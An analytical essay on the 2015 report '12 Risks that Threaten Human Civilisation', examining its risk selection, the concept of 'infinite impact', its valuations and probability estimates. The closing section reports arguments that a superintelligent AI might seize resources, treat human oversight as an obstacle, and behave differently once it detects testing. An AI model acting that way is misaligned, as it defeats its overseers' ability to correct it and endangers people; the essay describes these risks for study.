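# The 2015 report "12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation" and its concept of infinite impact

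## Who wrote the report and how it chose twelve risks

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* is a report of about 200 pages by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Stockholm, published it in February 2015. It covers dangers that could end human civilisation or even all human life, an outcome Pamlin and Armstrong call "infinite impact". They name twelve dangers, from nuclear war and asteroids to artificial intelligence (AI), give rough probabilities for most of them, and ask governments and companies to treat them as a separate category.

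Pamlin and Armstrong call their list the first science-based one of its kind. Lists of ways the world might end already existed in 2015, and the report's bibliography includes many of them, such as Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) and *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Pamlin and Armstrong added an explicit procedure for choosing risks, so their claim to be first depends on how good that procedure is.

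### The Foundation and the authors

László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), a financial analyst born in Budapest, set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 with a gift of 500 million Swedish kronor. According to the Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he was a professional illusionist before he fled to Sweden in 1956, and later became one of the world's most successful private investors. In 2009 he published a book on the greatest threats to humanity. Pamlin and Armstrong call his work the basis of their report, and he wrote its preface, in which he asks what probability of a global catastrophe people are prepared to accept. He thought politicians had never faced this question because scientists and the media concentrate on the most likely outcome. He also thought no existing body could take the global decisions that an answer would require.

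Pamlin, the Foundation's executive project manager for global risks, ran the project and wrote and edited all but one chapter. Armstrong wrote the other chapter under Pamlin's direction. It is by far the longest and goes through the twelve risks one at a time. Armstrong therefore wrote most of the material on AI, and Pamlin most of the material on infinite impact. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, helped develop the selection method and led the literature review. Armstrong was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

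### Risk and the far end of the curve

People usually calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its impact. Suppose a flood has one chance in two of killing 1,000 people, and a pandemic has one chance in a thousand of killing two billion. The expected number of deaths is 500 for the flood and two million for the pandemic. The pandemic is therefore a risk 4,000 times larger, even though it is 500 times less likely.

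A single danger also has many possible outcomes. Plotted by severity and probability, they typically form a hump with a long, thin tail towards the worst cases. Pamlin and Armstrong complain that governments, businesses and economists focus on the hump and ignore the far end of the tail. They partly blame the near-standard use of a 95% confidence interval, which they link to a habit of ignoring anything less than 5% likely. This explanation is loose, because a confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured a quantity, such as an average, and doesn't determine which outcomes can be ignored.

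Their example from climate research is better. They write that most reports on climate impacts leave warming beyond five or six degrees Celsius out of their tables and graphs. Yet research by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, often puts the probability of such impacts between 1% and 5%. They add that an IPCC summary for policymakers stressed the need to assess unlikely outcomes with large consequences but included nothing on impacts above four degrees.

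They give other reasons for the neglect. Extreme outcomes are hard to express in money, may lie a century or more away, and have no precedent. Economists discount future costs, counting them as smaller the later they come, which gives distant catastrophes almost no weight. States designed many of their tools for analysing risk to guard against deliberate attack, so accidents get less attention. And scientists who talk about extreme outcomes risk a reputation for scaremongering. The University of Cambridge's *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks* reports a similar complaint about governments from researchers there.

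The report's category overlaps with two older terms, "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". Bostrom's "existential risk" is the stricter of the two. The review *Extinction of the human species* summarises it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life descended from Earth prematurely, or permanently ruin most of its chances of a future worth having. An irrecoverable collapse that leaves survivors can therefore qualify. "Global catastrophic risk" has no agreed definition, and Pamlin and Armstrong object that people use it for anything from a few thousand deaths to the end of civilisation. They draw the three categories as nested circles, with global catastrophic risks outermost, existential risks inside them, and their own twelve in the middle. A risk belongs in the middle only if peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact and there are known ways of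 reducing it.

The second of those conditions rules out dangers that nobody can do anything about, because including them would serve none of the report's four goals, which Pamlin and Armstrong headed acknowledge, inspire, connect and deliver. They wanted decision-makers to recognise that the category exists and that most of the risks in it can be reduced, or even eliminated. They also wanted to publicise people already doing something about the risks, bring together leaders from different sectors (especially finance and security policy), and get concrete strategies adopted.

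### From 178 publications to a list

The selection drew on three sources: literature, organisations and expert workshops. Pamlin and Armstrong call this "methodological triangulation".

Baum's literature review started from a bibliography of 115 entries that he had compiled in 2011. He expanded it to 178 books, papers and reports by searching academic and popular databases and the reference lists of works already found. Searches for "human extinction" turned up research on memory, and "existential risk" turned up work on companies in danger of failing. "Global catastrophe" worked best, because researchers from many backgrounds use it and hardly anyone uses it for something else. The entries range from papers in economics and risk journals to a series in the online magazine *Slate* that let readers choose how America would end.

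From this collection the team picked out 40 surveys, meaning publications that discuss at least three global dangers. Only 22 were available when the counting began. The team also went through ten annual *Global Risks* reports from the World Economic Forum (WEF), the organisation behind the Davos meetings, and treated them as one source so that the WEF would not swamp the rest. (The breakdown of the surveys by type adds up to 30, so the 40 probably include the WEF's ten. In that case eight surveys went uncounted, and otherwise eighteen did.)

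The team then coded the texts, going through each one from beginning to end and marking in a spreadsheet which of 34 candidate risks it mentioned. Climate change came first with 21 mentions, followed by nuclear war with 18, pandemics with 17 and biodiversity loss with 15. AI and chemical pollution each had 11.

The team also looked at organisations to check that nothing important was missing from the literature. It started with about 180, selected the influential ones, and then kept the 19 that worked on several dangers. These included the Brookings Institution, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Club of Rome and the WEF. The team coded their websites with the same 34 categories. Climate change and nuclear war were the most common, with 13 organisations each, and pandemics had 12. Most of the organisations did not explain how they had chosen their dangers.

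The risks found in these reviews had to meet two criteria. A source had to contain some estimate of impact that pointed to a possible infinite impact, and people had to be able to change either the risk's probability or its impact. Supervolcanoes meet the second criterion because people can prepare for an eruption, even though they cannot prevent one.

The selection process ended with two workshops. Seventeen people met at the Future of Humanity Institute on 14 January 2014, and six, mostly from insurance and finance, met the next day at the London office of the reinsurer Munich Re. The participants removed nothing from the list and added one risk, global system collapse. Pamlin and Armstrong concede that little research could yet verify its possible impact, and that nobody had worked out which parts of the economic and political system would have to fail for it to happen, but they conclude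 that enough research existed to include it. They should have left it out by the standard of their innermost circle, which requires peer-reviewed estimates of probability.

Triangulation requires independent sources, and the three used here overlapped. Baum's institute supplied the original bibliography and the directory from which the team drew organisations. His institute and Armstrong's were both among the 19 organisations. Eight of the seventeen workshop participants in Oxford came from Armstrong's institute and two from Baum's. Bostrom is an author or editor of thirteen of the 178 publications, and Baum is an author of ten. The overlap is partly due to the small size of the field, in which the people who know the literature also wrote it. The workshops removed nothing from the list, but this mostly shows agreement within a group close to the people who made it.

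### The twelve, and what fell out

Pamlin and Armstrong sort the risks into four groups.

| Group | What its members have in common | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Economic and technological development already creates the danger | Extreme climate change; nuclear war; global pandemic; ecological catastrophe; global system collapse |
| Exogenic | The basic probability lies outside human control, but people can limit the damage | Major asteroid impact; supervolcano |
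| Emerging | The science is not yet advanced enough for a severe threat, but probably soon will be | Synthetic biology; nanotechnology; artificial intelligence; unknown consequences |
| Global policy | The danger comes from the way the world governs itself | Future bad global governance |

Global system collapse is an economic or social breakdown that spreads through networks, even ones whose individual parts are reliable. Nanotechnology here means manufacturing with atomic precision, which might let small groups build large arsenals. Bad governance covers both failing to solve solvable problems, such as absolute poverty, and building a worldwide totalitarian state. "Unknown consequences" covers whatever nobody has thought of yet. The entries are awkward to rank against one another because the list mixes events, technologies, a political condition and a catch-all category.

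Pamlin and Armstrong excluded many candidate risks for one or more of three reasons. The first was limited impact. A tsunami can devastate a coast, but it would affect far fewer than the two billion people the report uses as a benchmark. The second was the lack of any effective countermeasure. A gamma-ray burst, an immense explosion in space, would probably be unsurvivable if it happened close to Earth, and we can do nothing useful about it. The third was overlap with another risk on the list. Population growth aggravates climate change and ecological damage, but they see no large-scale harm that it would cause directly, so they treat it as a trend that worsens other risks.

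The second ground has nothing to do with how dangerous a risk is. It fits the report's goals well enough, but it means the twelve are the gravest risks people can do something about, which is a narrower claim than the title makes.

Many of the decisions rested on the third ground. Biodiversity loss was the fourth most mentioned danger in the surveys, but neither it nor resource depletion, with 13 mentions, has its own entry. Unknown risks were included after a single mention. Physics experiments that might create black holes, mentioned at least 13 times, were placed under unknown consequences, which is odd for a danger that someone has already described. Each decision is defensible, but the authors relied on judgement rather than the count, usually with a sentence or two of explanation. Different judgements can produce a different number of risks. *Facing disaster* (2018), another survey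 of the century's greatest dangers, has three broad classes: environmental degradation, the spread of destructive power through new technologies, and algorithms with the wrong values that exceed human intelligence.

### Attention and danger

A count of mentions mostly measures attention. Climate change got 21 and AI 11 because more writers of surveys had discussed climate change, so the counts don't establish which of the two is more likely to end civilisation. Pamlin and Armstrong had reason to distrust attention as a guide. They reprint a chart of Bostrom's showing far fewer academic papers on human extinction than on dung beetles, and their complaint about the far tail is that experts look in the wrong place.

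The team also coded generously, counting any passage that came close to one of the 34 dangers. A general discussion of nuclear weapons counted as a mention of nuclear war, even if the writer might have meant a single bomb. Pamlin and Armstrong acknowledge this and argue that a book focused on global dangers would have discussed the larger version. They may be right, but the inference inflates the totals for familiar subjects, which people write about for many other reasons.

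This method is in tension with Pamlin and Armstrong's criticism of the WEF's survey. Experts in that survey score each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood over ten years, and again for impact, and decide for themselves what the numbers mean. Pamlin and Armstrong rightly classify the result as risk perception rather than risk assessment, and note that the WEF does too. They add that such surveys omit asteroids, AI and large volcanic eruptions in favour of troubles likely within five years. But their own count also measures perception, if indirectly, because it records what writers and organisations chose to mention, and it includes ten of the WEF's reports.

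Their defence would have to be the impact filter, which the WEF's survey lacks. A danger was considered further only if a source gave some estimate pointing to an infinite impact. On paper, this tests severity, but the method chapter does not show which publications passed the test for each risk.

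## What "infinite impact" means and whether the idea holds up

Pamlin and Armstrong call an impact infinite if all human life ends, or if civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. They use the word "infinite" because these outcomes are permanent. Their definition of collapse, adapted from the scholar Jared Diamond, is a drastic, worldwide and long-lasting fall in both human population and political, economic and social complexity. Such a collapse does not count as an infinite impact if the survivors eventually rebuild.

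The report doesn't always keep to this wording. Its executive summary equates an infinite impact with the end of civilisation or of human life and doesn't mention recovery. An endnote on collapse replaces "and" with "and/or", so a worldwide failure of institutions could qualify even if few people died. The definition also has a gap. If a few million people survived as farmers for the rest of history and lived tolerably well, civilisation would never recover, but the impact wouldn't count as infinite because there would be no great suffering.

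### From disaster to extinction

Pamlin and Armstrong don't think any of the twelve risks is likely to cause an infinite impact directly, and they think some physically cannot. They therefore add the "infinite impact threshold", the level of damage that can lead first to a collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact.

Armstrong's account of climate change shows how such a chain might run. Warming of 6°C could make the poorest countries uninhabitable and cause famine and mass migration. Together with damage to agriculture in richer countries, this could lead to global conflict and collapse. A pandemic might then kill the scattered survivors. The collapse could also speed up the warming if people had been cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere, because temperatures would climb quickly once the spraying stopped.

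People can still interrupt the progression from disaster to collapse to extinction. Whether a disaster turns into a collapse depends on the resilience of societies and ecosystems, on preparations such as plans for keeping governments running, and on politics among the survivors. Recovery from a collapse depends on how much technical knowledge people preserve. Pamlin and Armstrong suggest storing food and tools, and teaching the crews of nuclear submarines how to help rebuild. A second industrial revolution would have to manage without easily accessible coal and oil, though plenty of refined aluminium would be available. AI may lead to extinction without a collapse first, because Armstrong considers extremely intelligent AI more likely to cause extinction than any lesser harm.

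Nobody knows how much damage would start such a chain. The tentative figure from the Oxford workshop is two billion people dying relatively quickly, more than a quarter of everyone alive in 2015. For comparison, the report cites estimates that the Second World War killed at most 3.1% of the world's population and the Mongol conquests 7.5%. Pamlin and Armstrong admit that the figure is inexact, that deaths are only one factor and that different risks probably have very different thresholds. They also expect the threshold to fall as societies and ecosystems become less resilient.

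The report uses the figure of two billion people throughout, but to count very different things. When Pamlin and Armstrong explain which risks they left out, they require two billion people "negatively affected". In the chapter on probabilities, the threshold is two billion people suffering for an ecological collapse, but two billion deaths for a pandemic. A severe worldwide recession could negatively affect two billion people, yet they exclude fiscal crises and unemployment as obviously of another magnitude. Their probabilities of crossing the threshold therefore don't all refer to the same amount of damage.

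### Why not "existential risk"?

Bostrom's "existential risk" partly inspired the category, but Pamlin and Armstrong rejected the name. They note that academics also use "existential impact" for effects on a person's own life, and they wanted a practical tool for policymakers rather than a philosophical concept like Bostrom's. They also wanted people to use an agreed method to decide which risks belong in the innermost of their three circles. Researchers still use the terms for the two outer circles. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk and gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe.

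The circles don't nest as neatly as the drawing suggests. Bostrom's definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life", and CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies apocalypses, points out that the phrase might one day mean AI. If machines replaced humanity and flourished, the end of all human life would be an infinite impact, but it might not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

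In most other respects "infinite impact" is the narrower term, so it avoids a common criticism of "existential risk". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of a future with the most advanced technology possible. By his definition, they argue, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would put the two in the same class, and want researchers to separate the study of extinction from judgements about which futures are best.

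Pamlin and Armstrong's definition mostly meets this demand. The billion-year society has neither died out nor collapsed, so it does not count as an infinite impact. Their twelfth risk, bad global governance, is harder to defend. A stable world dictatorship need not involve a collapse, and Armstrong concedes that there is no impartial way to rank it against billions of deaths.

*12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* uses the word "infinite" because many of the difficulties with these risks come from economic theory and because, in the report's view, the word carries no moral judgement. The report rejects "unacceptable risk" on the grounds that citizens should decide what is acceptable, and "apocalyptic risk" because of its religious associations. It states that "infinite" isn't meant in the mathematical sense, since nothing in reality can be infinite. It finds "infinite risk" the least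 bad name in some areas. In others it prefers "xrisks" or "human risk of ruin", which borrows the term that gamblers and insurers use for losing all one's capital. The report leaves the final choice to others.

### The ethical argument

The ethical argument starts from the fact that a very small group of people alive today can make decisions that affect every later generation. If humanity lasts another 50 million years, as Pamlin and Armstrong assume, the 12,000 years since settled agriculture began would be 0.024% of its history. Scaled to a life of 100 years, counted from conception, that is less than nine days.

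The report adds, following Bostrom, that people cannot learn from this kind of mistake. Societies usually become safer by trial and error, but after an infinite impact nobody can try again. Existing institutions and instincts are also a poor guide, because they developed in response to smaller dangers. The report's historical example is the physicist Edward Teller's calculation that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. The document LA-602 concluded that it would not, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". In such a case, people have to rely on the calculation, because the only full test is to set off the bomb.

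Pamlin and Armstrong then imagine a game of Russian roulette in which the player bets the lives of everyone on Earth. They expect most people to refuse at any odds and for any prize. Many would add that no one has the right to play on behalf of others, least of all people not yet born. The report's general principle is that no gain can outweigh even a small probability of an infinite negative impact.

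Russian roulette is a good analogy for a reckless new gamble, but a player can avoid all of its risk by refusing to play. Nobody can opt out of the risk from asteroids, and nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases already exist. Society usually has to choose between more risk and less, or between one risk and another. Pamlin and Armstrong make such choices themselves. They don't want to stop work on synthetic biology, nanotechnology or AI, even though each is on their list, because they think these technologies will be critical to solving other problems. They also ask what probability of an infinite impact society can accept for now, which would be pointless if no gain could outweigh even a small probability.

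### Putting a price on everyone

Pamlin and Armstrong's economic argument is that cost-benefit analysis and discounting fail when humanity is at stake. To compare safety measures, governments put a monetary value on a human life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The United States Environmental Protection Agency, for example, uses $7.4 million. Pamlin and Armstrong accept this for ordinary risks, but they argue that without humans there would be no economy and no need for priorities. This is true after an extinction, but it doesn't help the people who must decide beforehand how much to spend on prevention, because they are alive and have limited budgets.

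Pamlin and Armstrong have a better case against discounting. The economist William Nordhaus defends discounting by arguing that money should go where it most helps later generations. Pamlin and Armstrong reply that after an infinite impact there are no later generations to help. They add that Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, who disagreed publicly over the right discount rate for climate change, both left out the possibility of an infinite impact. Armstrong, citing the economist Martin Weitzman, notes that the estimated harm from climate change depends on the discount rate a modeller chooses.

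Nordhaus's graphs show that if he assumes a sharp climate tipping point at 3.5°C, the best temperature target is very close to that point, because damage rises steeply beyond it. Pamlin and Armstrong accept this result but object that the tipping point drops out of the calculation if it is far enough in the future, even when present emissions push the climate over it.

Pamlin and Armstrong build on a calculation by the American judge Richard Posner to show what happens without discounting. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner valued six billion people at $50,000 each and doubled the result to cover all future generations. He acknowledged that without discounting, the benefit of preventing such catastrophes would often approach infinity. Pamlin and Armstrong replace the doubling with a count of future people. If humanity lasts 50 million years, with six billion people alive at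 a time and each living 100 years, there will be 500,000 generations and 3 quadrillion people. They also try a higher value of $28 million per life, which Posner suggested for catastrophic risks.

| People counted | Value per life | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | $50,000 | $300 trillion |
| 12 billion (Posner's doubling) | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| 12 billion | $28 million | $336 quadrillion |
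| 3 quadrillion | $50,000 | $150 quintillion |
| 3 quadrillion | $28 million | $84 sextillion |

The report prints the last total as $86 sextillion instead of $84 sextillion, but this arithmetic error matters far less than the assumptions. Pamlin and Armstrong call their assumptions conservative, but they also cite an average lifespan of about one million years for a mammal species, which would cut the total to $1.7 sextillion. The $84 sextillion is about a billion times what the world economy produced in 2015, so it can't represent what anybody would or could pay. The $28 million comes from what people will pay to avoid plane crashes, and nobody can scale that up to the whole species.

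The sum also counts a person who never exists as a loss equal to the death of someone alive. Cremer and Kemp note that many people may not share this view, and they cite research in which support for adding future people depended on the context. Pamlin and Armstrong avoid the dispute in their definition, which refers only to extinction and collapse, but their valuation depends on treating the two losses as equal.

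The present value of a distant loss depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose, in an example not taken from the report, that the whole loss of $84 sextillion falls 1,000 years from now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it is worth about $12 billion today. At 1%, it is worth about $4 quintillion, over 300 million times as much. Discounting reduces the loss far less over shorter periods. If the loss came in 100 years, it would still be worth about $4.4 sextillion today at a 3% rate.

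### When every option is infinitely bad

Pamlin and Armstrong say they don't mean infinity literally, but their ethical principle holds in every case only if the loss is infinite. If a loss is finite, a large enough gain can always outweigh a small enough chance of it. But an infinite loss causes a problem familiar from Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

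The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the arithmetic. Multiplying infinity by any positive number gives infinity, and adding a finite number to it changes nothing. The same rules apply to an infinite loss. Let *p* be the probability that an option leads to an infinite impact, and *v* the finite value of the option if it doesn't. The expected value is

*p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × *v* = −∞

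for any *p* above zero. A policy with one chance in ten of ending humanity and a policy with one chance in a billion both come out at minus infinity. Since nearly everything a government might do carries some such chance, expected value can no longer rank its options.

In Pascal's case, every action becomes infinitely good instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ignores the wager and eats a hamburger. This person might still end up believing in God, and a small chance of an infinite reward is worth as much as a large chance, so eating the hamburger has the same expected value as believing.

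One solution, from the philosopher George Schlesinger, is to choose by the probability of the infinite outcome when expected values are infinite. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012) defends the same rule, and *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* offers a more technical solution that compares options by the ratios between their values. For infinite impacts, Schlesinger's rule would mean choosing the option that makes one least likely. This is close to Pamlin and Armstrong's demand that society make reducing these probabilities a top priority.

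The rule restores a ranking, but it lets finite benefits count only as tie-breakers. If one policy would end absolute poverty and another would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, the rule always selects the second. Pamlin and Armstrong could hardly accept this, since they count the failure to relieve absolute poverty as a form of disastrous governance. Also, no one can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to apply the rule.

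Another solution is to replace infinity with a very large number. Pamlin and Armstrong offer their sextillions to readers who are unwilling or unable to calculate with infinity. Options then have different expected values, and poverty counts again. But the number is so large that tiny probabilities still dominate the calculation. At $84 sextillion, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth $84 billion, and nobody could check whether a policy had achieved this. The choice of number is also nearly arbitrary. Pamlin and Armstrong quote Bostrom's estimates of 10³⁴ future years of human life, or 10⁵⁴ if most minds run on computers, and either would give a far larger total than theirs. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* discusses problems with infinite values, finite values and extremely low probabilities.

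The probabilities are also unreliable because an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in every thousand such calculations contains a serious error. If the true chance in those cases is one in ten thousand, errors alone contribute one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues apply this argument to estimates of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Their argument supports Pamlin and Armstrong's view that uncertainty is no reason to wait, but it also makes any product of a tiny probability and a huge loss hard to trust.

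### Setting a limit

The most promising solution comes from safety engineering, and Pamlin and Armstrong discuss it only briefly. Engineers use F-N curves, which plot the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). They divide the graph into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks in the middle band should be reduced until further measures would cost too much for the benefit. Risks in the bottom band need no further action. The dividing lines slope downwards, so deadlier accidents must be rarer. With a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a steeper slope, they must be rarer still.

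Some local projects also have a vertical line, an absolute limit on deaths that applies however unlikely the accident is. The report reprints an example set at 1,000 deaths. Pamlin and Armstrong suggest that the infinite threshold could serve as such a limit worldwide, which would encourage people to build systems that cannot do more than a certain amount of damage. *The need for a new narrative*, published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, summarises a paper that similarly argues that nobody should trade existential risks off against other objectives and that limits may work better than formal risk assessment.

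A limit avoids the arithmetic of infinity because it requires no multiplication. It also fits a disclaimer that "infinite" is not a quantity, since the word then just marks outcomes that must not be traded off against other things. Nuclear weapons are a good candidate for a limit because countries could agree to keep their combined arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter, whatever they believe about the probability of war. A limit is much less useful against supervolcanoes, which nobody can make smaller. Engineers can also rarely prove that an accident is impossible, so somebody still has to decide which probabilities are low enough to ignore.

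Someone also has to decide where to set the threshold. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to leaving the acceptable risk of catastrophe to the personal criteria of whichever scientists an experiment's managers choose to consult. Pamlin and Armstrong agree that the world's citizens should decide, but their own threshold of two billion people came from a workshop of risk experts.

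## The probability estimates and the argument about artificial intelligence

For most of the twelve risks, Pamlin and Armstrong estimate both the chance of crossing the infinite impact threshold and the chance of an infinite impact. Their estimates cover the next 100 years, or 200 for climate change because the climate responds slowly to emissions. They chose a century because small annual risks add up. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63.4% chance of occurring at least once in 100 years.

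| Risk | Crossing the threshold | Infinite impact | Share of crossings that become infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate | – |
| Global system collapse | No estimate | No estimate | – |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
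| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | All |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Future bad global governance | No estimate | No estimate | – |

The last column is not in the report. It is the second probability divided by the first.

### Where the numbers came from

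Pamlin and Armstrong call the figures "placeholder estimates". They say they only collected existing estimates, that all of them are very rough, and that some may change by orders of magnitude. They planned to improve the estimates in a later phase with simulations, structured questioning of experts, and fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could cause a disaster.

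The endnotes list sources for most of the figures but don't explain how the figures were derived from them. The sources for nuclear war include an analysis by the engineer Martin Hellman, research on nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause) and an interview on a blog. Those for ecological catastrophe include conversations with Johan Rockström, a member of the Foundation's own board. The note for super-volcanoes is empty. For pandemics, the report acknowledges that most existing estimates concern milder outbreaks and that very few cover one that kills two billion people, but it still gives a figure of 5%.

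The AI estimate comes from an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute ran in 2008, and from a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel and its readers' comments. Pamlin and Armstrong describe the AI figures as guesses by interested experts, and say that only a small group of people had made such estimates, many of them with "a passion for AI". The 2008 survey is also the only source for the estimate for unknown consequences.

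The report's definition of its category requires peer-reviewed estimates, but three of the twelve risks have no such estimate. Two more depend on an informal survey, so either the definition is wrong or the list includes risks that don't meet it.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 numerical claims of this kind and criticised the report for lacking a transparent method for its probabilities. Some of the report's sources also have problems. Hellman, for example, multiplied the probabilities of four events that could turn a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 into a nuclear war, but according to Beard and colleagues he openly selected evidence so as not to seem alarmist. They also show that two teams using the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory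 research on influenza got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Pamlin and Armstrong argue that without a number, planners tend to act as if the probability were zero. This is a good reason to publish a rough figure. They also deserve credit for rating each risk on how well people understand the path to disaster, how much data exists, and what kind of estimate is available, so readers can see that the asteroid and AI figures are very different kinds of estimate. But readers would need the calculation behind a number to check or update it.

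### What the table implies

By these figures, a nuclear war that crosses the threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an infinite impact. "12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation" therefore treats recovery as very likely after almost any nuclear war, even one that killed two billion people. It treats recovery from a pandemic as even more likely, because a disease leaves buildings, machines and most of the ecosystem intact.

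Some of these ratios are hard to reconcile. Armstrong writes that the effects of a super-volcano are best compared with those of a nuclear war, since both would fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight. Yet in the table, an irrecoverable outcome is 15 times more likely after an eruption that crosses the threshold than after a war that does. Perhaps the authors had larger eruptions in mind, but they don't say so.

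If the risks are independent, the report's threshold figures imply about a 20% chance that at least one of them will cross the threshold, even excluding AI. The report doesn't give this total, which is easy to miss in a table of small percentages.

Excluding AI, the estimated probabilities of infinite impact add up to about 0.14%, and nearly three quarters of that comes from unknown consequences. The upper bound for AI is about 74 times that total, while the lower bound is zero. A government therefore can't tell from the table whether AI is by far the greatest danger on the list or no danger at all.

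Later research allows a rough check of the report's other figures. The review *Extinction of the human species* reports a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit Earth in the coming century, roughly a twelfth of the report's threshold figure, although a smaller asteroid might also cause a global catastrophe. Estimates for eruptions as large as that of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, range from one every 60,000 years to one every six million. The report's figure of 0.002% a century, or one every five million years, is close to the lowest of these rates.

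The disagreement is much wider for synthetic biology. *Extinction of the human species* cites one study that calls the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low, and an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of 1 in 30 over the coming century. Ord's figure is more than 300 times the report's 0.01%. If his is closer, the report greatly understates the risk, and its comparison between AI and the other risks would change substantially.

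### The argument about AI

Armstrong's case for treating AI as a possible cause of extinction is a chain of claims, and each needs separate attention.

The argument starts with the claim that people may build an AI with roughly human skills, at a date nobody can predict. Armstrong had studied past forecasts with the researcher Kaj Sotala and considered expert opinion on the subject very unreliable. He stressed that such an AI might come much sooner or much later than expected. Researchers also had hardly any data, according to the probability chapter, because nobody could yet simulate even a simple version of AI. That is out of date, since general-purpose AI systems are now in everyday use and researchers can experiment on them. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a rapidly growing number of research leaders think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible within decades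 or even years. This part of the argument is much stronger than it was in 2015.

*12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* next claims that human-level AI would not stay at human level. It would benefit from every improvement in computer speed, and its owners could train it for a profession and then copy it as often as they liked. If it became good at computer research, it could improve itself, use the added ability to improve itself further, and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

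The main objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises an AI's ability by 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never reaches 20 points. If each round instead adds more than the last, the growth in ability accelerates. Armstrong discusses this objection in an endnote, and adds that intelligence may not turn into power. He doubts that any being, however persuasive, could get 99% of Britain to vote for its party, and he notes that experiments take time. An AI that automated most research might still have to wait for computers, factories and laboratories. Progress could then be very fast but not explosive, which would give people more time to react.

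Armstrong then argues that extremely intelligent AI would be hard for its makers and international regulators to control. He describes three kinds of project that aim to make it safer. "Friendly AI" would have goals compatible with human survival. "Oracle AI" would have few ways of acting on the world. "Reduced impact" AI would have goals that give it a reason to change the world as little as possible. None of these was a finished solution. In 2015, only three small organisations and some private individuals worked mainly on the dangers of AI.

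Competition makes AI harder to control. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race in which teams can save time by cutting back on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Surprisingly, it also grows when the teams know how far along they and their rivals are.

Developers may not have to solve the whole problem in advance, because they can build weaker systems first, see what goes wrong and fix it. This is an advantage over the situation Armstrong imagined, in which the first dangerous AI might also be the first one anybody could study. But developers can test only the situations they think of, and a system that detects it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

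The argument also depends on what goals an AI would pursue. Armstrong claims that almost any initial goal would lead an extremely intelligent AI to increase its own intelligence and acquire as many resources as it could, because both are useful for nearly everything. Such an AI could harm people without hating them. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive.

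Armstrong's argument works best for an AI that tries to achieve as much as possible of something. The report's definition of AI practically assumes this, since it describes agents that act to maximise their chances of success. A system that performs a limited task and then stops has much less use for extra power. "Almost all goals" also refers to the range of possible goals, and developers don't choose from that range at random. Still, customers want AI that can pursue long and difficult projects with little supervision, and Armstrong's reasoning applies best to those systems.

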